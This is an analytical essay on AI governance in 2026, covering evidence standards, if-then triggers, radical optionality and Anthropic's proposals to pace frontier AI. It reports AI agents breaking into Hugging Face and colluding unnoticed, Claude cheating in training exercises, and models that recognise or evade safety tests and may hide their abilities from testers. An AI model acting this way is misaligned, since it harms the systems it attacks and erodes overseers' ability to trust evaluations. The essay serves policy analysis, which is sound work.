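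The events of 2026 exposed a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any customer had adopted them. Gradual adoption doesn't protect against a system that does damage while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's staff also failed for weeks to notice that agents were colluding, which makes it harder to regard deception as a routine engineering problem. In Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, nobody is known to have been hurt, and one company's bad containment doesn't show that containment is impossible.

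Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those differences are large, because Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree about whether capable agents would develop such an ambition.

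Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would make them reconsider. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture that predates the break-in, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it. In August the two published an essay on two case studies, which their *At a glance* lists as "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The word "yet" leaves open the possibility that agents will be able to do it later. A legislator who finds their view persuasive has good reason to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, because a rapid rise would undermine the case for relying on resilience.

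### The dispute over standards of evidence

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for rules based on empirical evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, argued similarly that governments should hold evidence of risk to a high standard before adopting "highly committal" policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that too high a standard can prevent people from ever getting the evidence.

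Companies decide much of what the public learns about AI. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers often warn companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A record of success can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before the disaster.

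Casper and colleagues also draw on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, had helped the company delay regulation. He later wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

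These cases show that industries can demand evidence as a delaying tactic, but not that the people now asking for evidence about AI are doing so, or that AI is as dangerous as tobacco. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger proved real. Winter and Bullock offer nuclear power as an opposing case. They think excessive regulation kept people dependent on dirtier energy and probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. The evidence about tobacco also differs in kind from the evidence about superintelligence, because doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers, while nobody can yet observe a superintelligence.

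The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce information and usually cost little.

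They propose 15 measures, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and incident reports. Courts could also compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would make careless documents riskier for the company. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

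The two sides now disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. By July 2025 Bommasani's group was itself recommending incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers. The group also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited scientific uncertainty. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before adopting a substantive rule, such as a limit on training.

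Rules meant to produce evidence can also fail to produce it. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and hasn't said whether it reported to the EU's AI Office a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, thinks legal uncertainty about which incidents companies must report may partly explain this. Even complete reports might not settle the contested premise, since they would describe today's agents and not far more capable ones.

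### Triggers and radical optionality

People who disagree about whether an event will happen can sometimes agree on what to do if it does. In an if-then commitment, a rule takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law might require developers to pause training if a model copies itself to outside computers without permission. Someone who thinks that will never happen loses little by voting for the law, while someone who expects it soon gets a response that is settled before a crisis.

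If a legislature had passed a law in 2024 requiring an outside audit whenever AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, the Hugging Face incident would have triggered an audit. Instead, commentators spent months arguing about what the incident meant. Agreeing on a trigger in advance wouldn't have settled that argument, but the audit could have started while it continued.

Winter and Bullock build a broader strategy on this idea, which they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid overregulating now while acquiring the information, staff and legal powers they might need later. The strategy rests on four assumptions:

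1. There is a real possibility that AI will bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage its risks and benefits.
3. Any technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity to oversee it.

None of these assumptions includes the claim that AI will seek power, which is a large advantage when that claim is disputed. A legislator could accept all four because of the threat of cyberattacks.

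Most of the specific proposals would place little burden on companies. A reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than legislators, to define which models a law covers, because agencies can update definitions faster. SB 1047 fixed its $100 million threshold in the text, and within months of its passage the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model.

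Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on these preparations, and that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth funding. This goes too far, as the longtermist premise does. It also isn't clear that governments could use the money well. Bullock (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, so funding could grow a lot before unlimited budgets become relevant.

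RAND recommends a similar strategy for the United States. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), the strategy includes "break-glass" plans for a crisis and, like CFG's list, technology for verifying international agreements.

Bullock acknowledges that libertarians may think a government with new powers will find reasons to use them, and that people who favour strict rules may think preparation isn't enough. A commenter on the article adds that building the capacity to act is easier than deciding when to use it. Another points out that, since a Supreme Court ruling in June, the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build an expert staff that lasts from one administration to the next.

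### Whether a trigger would fire in time

A trigger is useful only if it fires early enough for people to respond before the danger arrives. Responding includes testing the model, interpreting the results, making a decision and enforcing it.

Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months, and the trigger for a response is set at a quarter of the dangerous level. The two remaining doublings give 12 months of warning, which is enough time for a response that takes six months. If AI begins to speed up its own development and the ability doubles every two months, the warning shrinks to four months and the response comes too late. Setting the trigger at a sixteenth of the dangerous level would give eight months, but would also cause more false alarms.

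If capable AI systems tend to seek power, as the contested premise holds, some of them may have a reason to hide their abilities from testers and the skill to do it. A trigger based on test results is therefore least reliable if the premise is true, which is also when the trigger matters most. One solution is to act when a developer can no longer show that a model lacks the dangerous ability, without waiting for proof that the model has it. That would catch danger earlier but also delay many harmless models.

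OpenAI faced this kind of uncertainty in August 2026, when it announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework, in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had then dismantled the team that assessed whether models reach such thresholds. Bilge was writing for ControlAI, which wants a ban and has reason to put this in the worst light. Still, a company that controls both the threshold and the people who measure it can weaken a trigger by reorganising. A legal trigger should therefore name an outside tester and apply during training and internal use as well as before release.

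Radical optionality also has a timing problem. Winter and Bullock say that building capacity takes years and that governments can do it without significantly slowing AI. Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two and thinks AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. He therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, until the security and governance needed to stop later are in place. Preparing without slowing down would take too long if Christiano's forecast is right, but if it is wrong, his slowdown would delay useful technology while governments built institutions they could have built anyway.

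### The cost of each mistake

The table compares strict limits, such as a halt to training, with light rules and preparation. It simplifies the premise to the claim that people would lose control of very capable AI.

| Policy now | People would lose control | People would keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | The limits may prevent a catastrophe if other countries adopt them too. | **Acting wrongly:** medicines and income arrive late, existing companies gain power, and the limits may be hard to repeal. |
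| Light rules and preparation | **Waiting wrongly:** a catastrophe follows if the response comes too late. | Companies and taxpayers bear a small cost, and the benefits arrive on time. |

If failing to impose strict limits when they are needed would be 50 times as bad as imposing them needlessly, the limits are the better choice when the chance of losing control is above about 2%. If it would be only ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9%. Both figures assume that the limits would work and ignore their drawbacks if they turn out to be necessary. Policymakers still need to estimate the probability, but the threshold depends heavily on how much worse one mistake is than the other, which people can discuss without forecasting anything about AI.

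Supporters of strict limits can argue that a legislature can repeal a mistaken law, whereas nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control. This argument is strong, but repeal can take a long time. The US government eventually lifted its restrictions on encryption software, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, but Winter and Bullock think that the barriers to nuclear power still prevent it from being cost-effective. Repeal also can't undo the harm a law has already done, such as the deaths of people waiting for a treatment it delayed.

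A legislature can also reduce the harm from either mistake. Unnecessary strict limits do less damage if they expire after a year unless legislators renew them. Light rules are less dangerous if they come with a trigger, an outside tester and an agency that already has the power to stop training. The choice between strict limits and light rules then depends mainly on whether that agency could act within the warning time. If it couldn't, a temporary slowdown while the government builds the agency is easier to justify than a permanent ban, because the case for a slowdown depends on a forecast about the next few years rather than on the claim that nobody will ever control superintelligence.

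## A worked assessment: Anthropic's proposals from January to November 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted governments to make AI companies publish more about their safety work. By the end of November he wanted a law to stop companies from using a new model to help build its successor during the new model's first two or three months. Four essays record the change, and they suit this kind of assessment because readers can ask which new fact justified each tightening of his demands. Anthropic sells AI, would have to obey the rules it proposes and became a listed company in November, so its arguments need the same checks as a trade association's or a campaigner's.

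### The argument Amodei rejected and the one he kept

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei set out the usual case for expecting an AI takeover. According to this argument, developers train a model on many tasks, and power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns to seek power in general, and eventually seeks it in the real world at people's expense. This adds an account of training to the instrumental convergence argument. Amodei accused supporters of this case of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument" for "definitive proof".

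His main specific objection was that the argument assumes a model that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. According to Anthropic's research, models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among the resulting "personas". Thorstad makes a similar point about agents that have to weigh several goals against each other.

Amodei kept a weaker premise, that training is unpredictable and so some capable systems may behave in ways that are coherent, persistent and destructive, for whatever reason. A model might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players, or decide from its reading about morality that people deserve extermination for eating animals. Below, "the strong premise" is that training will inevitably make capable systems seek power, and "the weaker premise" is that it might make some of them dangerous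 in ways nobody foresaw.

He had some evidence for the weaker premise. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in its training exercises but left ways to do so. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person" and then misbehaved in other ways. This other misbehavior stopped when researchers instead told Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the exercises. A theory of power-seeking probably could not have predicted either the misbehavior or what stopped it.

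In January he thought transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, were the right place to start. Regulation imposes costs on companies that doubt the danger, and he conceded that they might be right. Much stronger action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". This resembles an if-then commitment without a specific trigger.

### June: outside testing and the power to block a release

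By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. It compared advanced AI to aircraft, which need technical approval before they carry passengers. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay. The proposal would require qualified outsiders to test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

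Most of this passes the removal test, as outside testing in general does, because the risk of misuse justifies it even without the weaker premise. Only the test for loss of control depends on the idea that a model might become dangerous by itself. Mythos isn't evidence for the strong premise either, since a model can be very good at breaking into networks without tending to do so unprompted.

Amodei's January essay contains a good objection to his June demand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of Anthropic's safety evaluations that it was being tested. When researchers altered another model's beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Tests before release are therefore better evidence of a model's capabilities than of how it would behave in use.

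### September and November: slower progress

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and asked companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. One reason was that progress had been much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

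He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should also set voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time.

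The demand soon changed as others reported it. Devor wrote in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Amodei favoured government-enforced pacing "or a full-on pause". That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's explanation that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles for legislation:

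- Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it in-house, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test these models, and the government could block training and in-house use as well as release.
- Embedded evaluators would check whether each company's safety practices worked as described.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
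- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic also took steps on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists a 14-day wait, a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, a pause in releasing new frontier models to the general public, and the transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these experiments, not permanent commitments.

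### What the new evidence bears on

Amodei had already written in January that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work and might build its own successor within one or two years. By November, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full recursive self-improvement as possible but not inevitable. Faster progress makes the search for faults more urgent, but it isn't evidence for or against the premise Amodei rejected.

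The agent incidents bear directly on the weaker premise. The agents worked together persistently and attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Before the summer, it was reasonable to doubt that misaligned behaviour would be so coherent outside a laboratory experiment.

The incidents also give a little support to the argument Amodei had rejected, because seeking access and allies to finish a task is close to the mechanism in his summary of that argument. They don't show that such behaviour is inevitable, but he had reason to take the argument more seriously in September than in January. His case for pacing doesn't depend on that argument, because he reasons from what the agents did to what a more capable swarm might do.

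His January standard required evidence of danger that is imminent, concrete, and specific enough to write rules for. The evidence on hacking ability meets it best, so the June demand has the firmest support. The September and November demands rely more on extrapolation from an incident that hurt nobody and did little economic damage. The forecast about hijacked computers can be checked by September 2027, although a successful slowdown would make the result harder to interpret.

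### The argument for the waiting period

The waiting period is the most original of the November proposals. Amodei wants it to work like a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The case for it can be written as seven premises.

| Premise | Label | Main support or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Companies already use AI to speed up work on the next models. | Fact | Companies' own figures on code and research |
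| Without a limit, AI could soon build its successors without human understanding. | Forecast | Recent progress, but the returns could shrink |
| A new model may have dangerous faults that its developer hasn't noticed. | Cause | Laboratory experiments and the 2026 incidents |
| People could find and correct enough of these faults in two or three months. | Cause | Models sometimes recognise tests |
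| Officials can tell which models are "significantly" more capable, and which research improves capabilities. | Definition | Much safety research also makes models more useful |
| Foreign rivals would not overtake the companies that wait. | Forecast | Depends on the American lead and on export controls |
| The added safety is worth the delay to AI's benefits. | Value | Depends on how long the delay is and how much risk it removes |

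The third premise is the weaker one that Amodei kept in January. The strong premise doesn't appear at all.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, discuss an open letter on pacing signed by more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies. In their reading, the letter implies a shorter argument, that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that governments should build the option to slow it down. They support preparations that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Their argument isn't enough to justify Amodei's waiting period, because companies would have to slow down before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous.

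A company might also get around the rule by training a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and saying that none was significantly more capable. The rule should therefore compare each new model with the best model that has already completed its wait. Anthropic's voluntary version exempts safety work, so somebody would have to decide whether that exemption covers a method that makes a model both more reliable and more capable.

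Removing the strong premise doesn't change the case for these proposals, but removing the weaker one as well leaves much less of it. The wait wouldn't stop a company from selling a model the day after training ended, so it would do little against criminals. The risk of ordinary accidents is a reason to check the code that AI writes for its successor, but not necessarily to wait 60 days. Concentration of power is a better reason to wait, since a company whose models improved one another could leave competitors and governments far behind. Slower automation would also give workers more time to adjust. Together these grounds might support a short wait and a duty to report how much research AI does, but they hardly justify letting an agency extend the wait substantially because nobody yet understands the model.

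### How much time the wait would buy

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 180 days. A 60-day wait would take up a third of that interval, and a 90-day wait half. If all progress depended on the newest model, each wait would delay the next model by at most 60 or 90 days. The real delay would be shorter, because staff would keep working with the previous model. The delays would add up over several generations, so the total could still exceed 90 days.

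The 60-day wait would also slow development more as the pace picked up. If new models came every 60 days, the wait would cover the whole interval between them, and companies would always be doing their research with a model one generation old. If progress stayed slow, the wait would affect less of the work and be less of a burden. The case for the wait therefore doesn't depend much on how fast people expect AI to improve.

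*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates the rule with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two sets of estimates are similar, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that his are very uncertain.

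In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Four months is much less than that. By Gould and Bostock's figures, as the wait lengthens from 14 to 60 days, each extra day adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate continued beyond 60 days, which is far from certain, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The clause that lets an agency extend the wait therefore matters more than the initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

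Anthropic's own measures would gain even less time. Lifland estimates that postponing the next model's training by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a measure can hurt a company's business a good deal and still do little to slow AI.

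The value of a four-month delay depends on how people use the time. Suppose the delay cost Americans $340 billion and removed 1% of the risk that everyone in the country dies. The rule would then pass on the AI experts' 2022 median and fail on the superforecasters' median, just as the cheap policy with the same figures does. If the time went unused and the delay removed only a tenth as much risk, the rule would fail on both.

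### What the critics get right

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *on the adolescence of technology* objects that what Amodei calls a "hidden assumption", the single-minded pursuit of a goal, is a carefully argued conclusion. The objection has some merit, because Amodei was criticising people who treat catastrophe as inevitable, which it isn't in the better versions of the argument. Carlsmith put the probability at about 5% in 2021, and Tarsney's theorems allow agents to have complicated preferences. Amodei's weaker premise is not far from Carlsmith's view. None of Amodei's demands relies on the strong premise, so this doesn't weaken them, but it does make his rejection of a pause more open to challenge.

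That rejection rests partly on his belief that AI can be built safely. Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it were false. In January Amodei did describe methods he was optimistic about, such as training Claude on a written set of values and examining the computations inside it. These are reasons for hope, but they don't show that the methods will work on far more capable systems. His colleague Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but the promise would mean more if he named the findings that would change his mind.

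Others think slowing down can't be enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only sensible thing is to stop. He calculates that six generations of models with a 14-day wait each would give humanity 84 more days. Like the 180-day illustration, this assumes that nothing else advances during the waits, which favors Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Sanders and Casar answered the November essay by renewing their call for a ban on superintelligence. It also quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

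These critics are probably right that the wait wouldn't prevent a catastrophe if aligning superintelligence takes many years. Lifland thinks it will, and wants an immediate pause in AI research and development followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China. But that alignment will take so long is another contested premise, and a stronger one than Amodei needs. Someone unsure about it can support the wait as a start without accepting that it is enough.

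The fifth principle has a different problem. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. A rule that allows development whenever safety has kept up could then give companies official approval while they continued dangerous development. Lifland would instead limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which officials could measure more easily.

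Other critics look at who would benefit. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would let the incumbents "close the club behind them".

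Testing and embedded evaluators cost money whatever a company's size, so they could deter a newcomer as it approached the frontier. The waiting period, by contrast, would mainly restrain the company with the most capable model and could help competitors catch up.

Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than an essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, agreed with much of the November essay. But in a post reprinted by Common Dreams, he wrote that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, which attempted none of what the essay describes. Common Dreams describes the bill as an October draft that would override some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. That is weaker than what Amodei had asked for in June. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should be a floor that states can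 build on, and promised to make legislation on the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests a fair test, which is to write the strong bill that the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

Governments had other objections. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected the September slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Neither objection addresses whether AI might be misaligned. The Global Times's objection has some basis, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips.

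Trump's objection can be partly checked with numbers. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the waiting period delayed American companies by 126 days and Chinese ones not at all, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of such a lead. That is a serious loss for anyone who thinks the race is decisive, and a reason to make an extension depend on what China does. The objection is weak against embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that a later White House accord advocated similar steps.

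### A verdict on each demand

None of Amodei's demands depends on the strong premise. In the table, "independent" means that a demand also survives without the weaker one.

| Demand | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and report incidents | Independent | Misuse and accidents are reason enough. |
| Test for hacking and weapons risks, with power to block release | Independent | Criminals could misuse an obedient model. |
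| Test for loss of control, with power to block release | Dependent on the weaker premise | The test matters only if a model might act dangerously by itself. |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent | Outsiders need some way to check a company's claims, though access to training is harder to justify without the weaker premise. |
| Risk assessments before training and in-house use | Dependent on the weaker premise | The risk of theft would justify only the part about security. |
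| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Dependent on the weaker premise | It also needs the forecast that AI will greatly speed up AI research. |
| Capability thresholds for training and deployment | Undetermined | Nobody has shown how to measure whether safety has kept up. |
| Coordination with China | Undetermined | Its value depends on terms and on methods of verification that don't yet exist. |
| No pause | Undetermined | It rests partly on the unproven claim that AI can be built safely, and partly on the race with China. |
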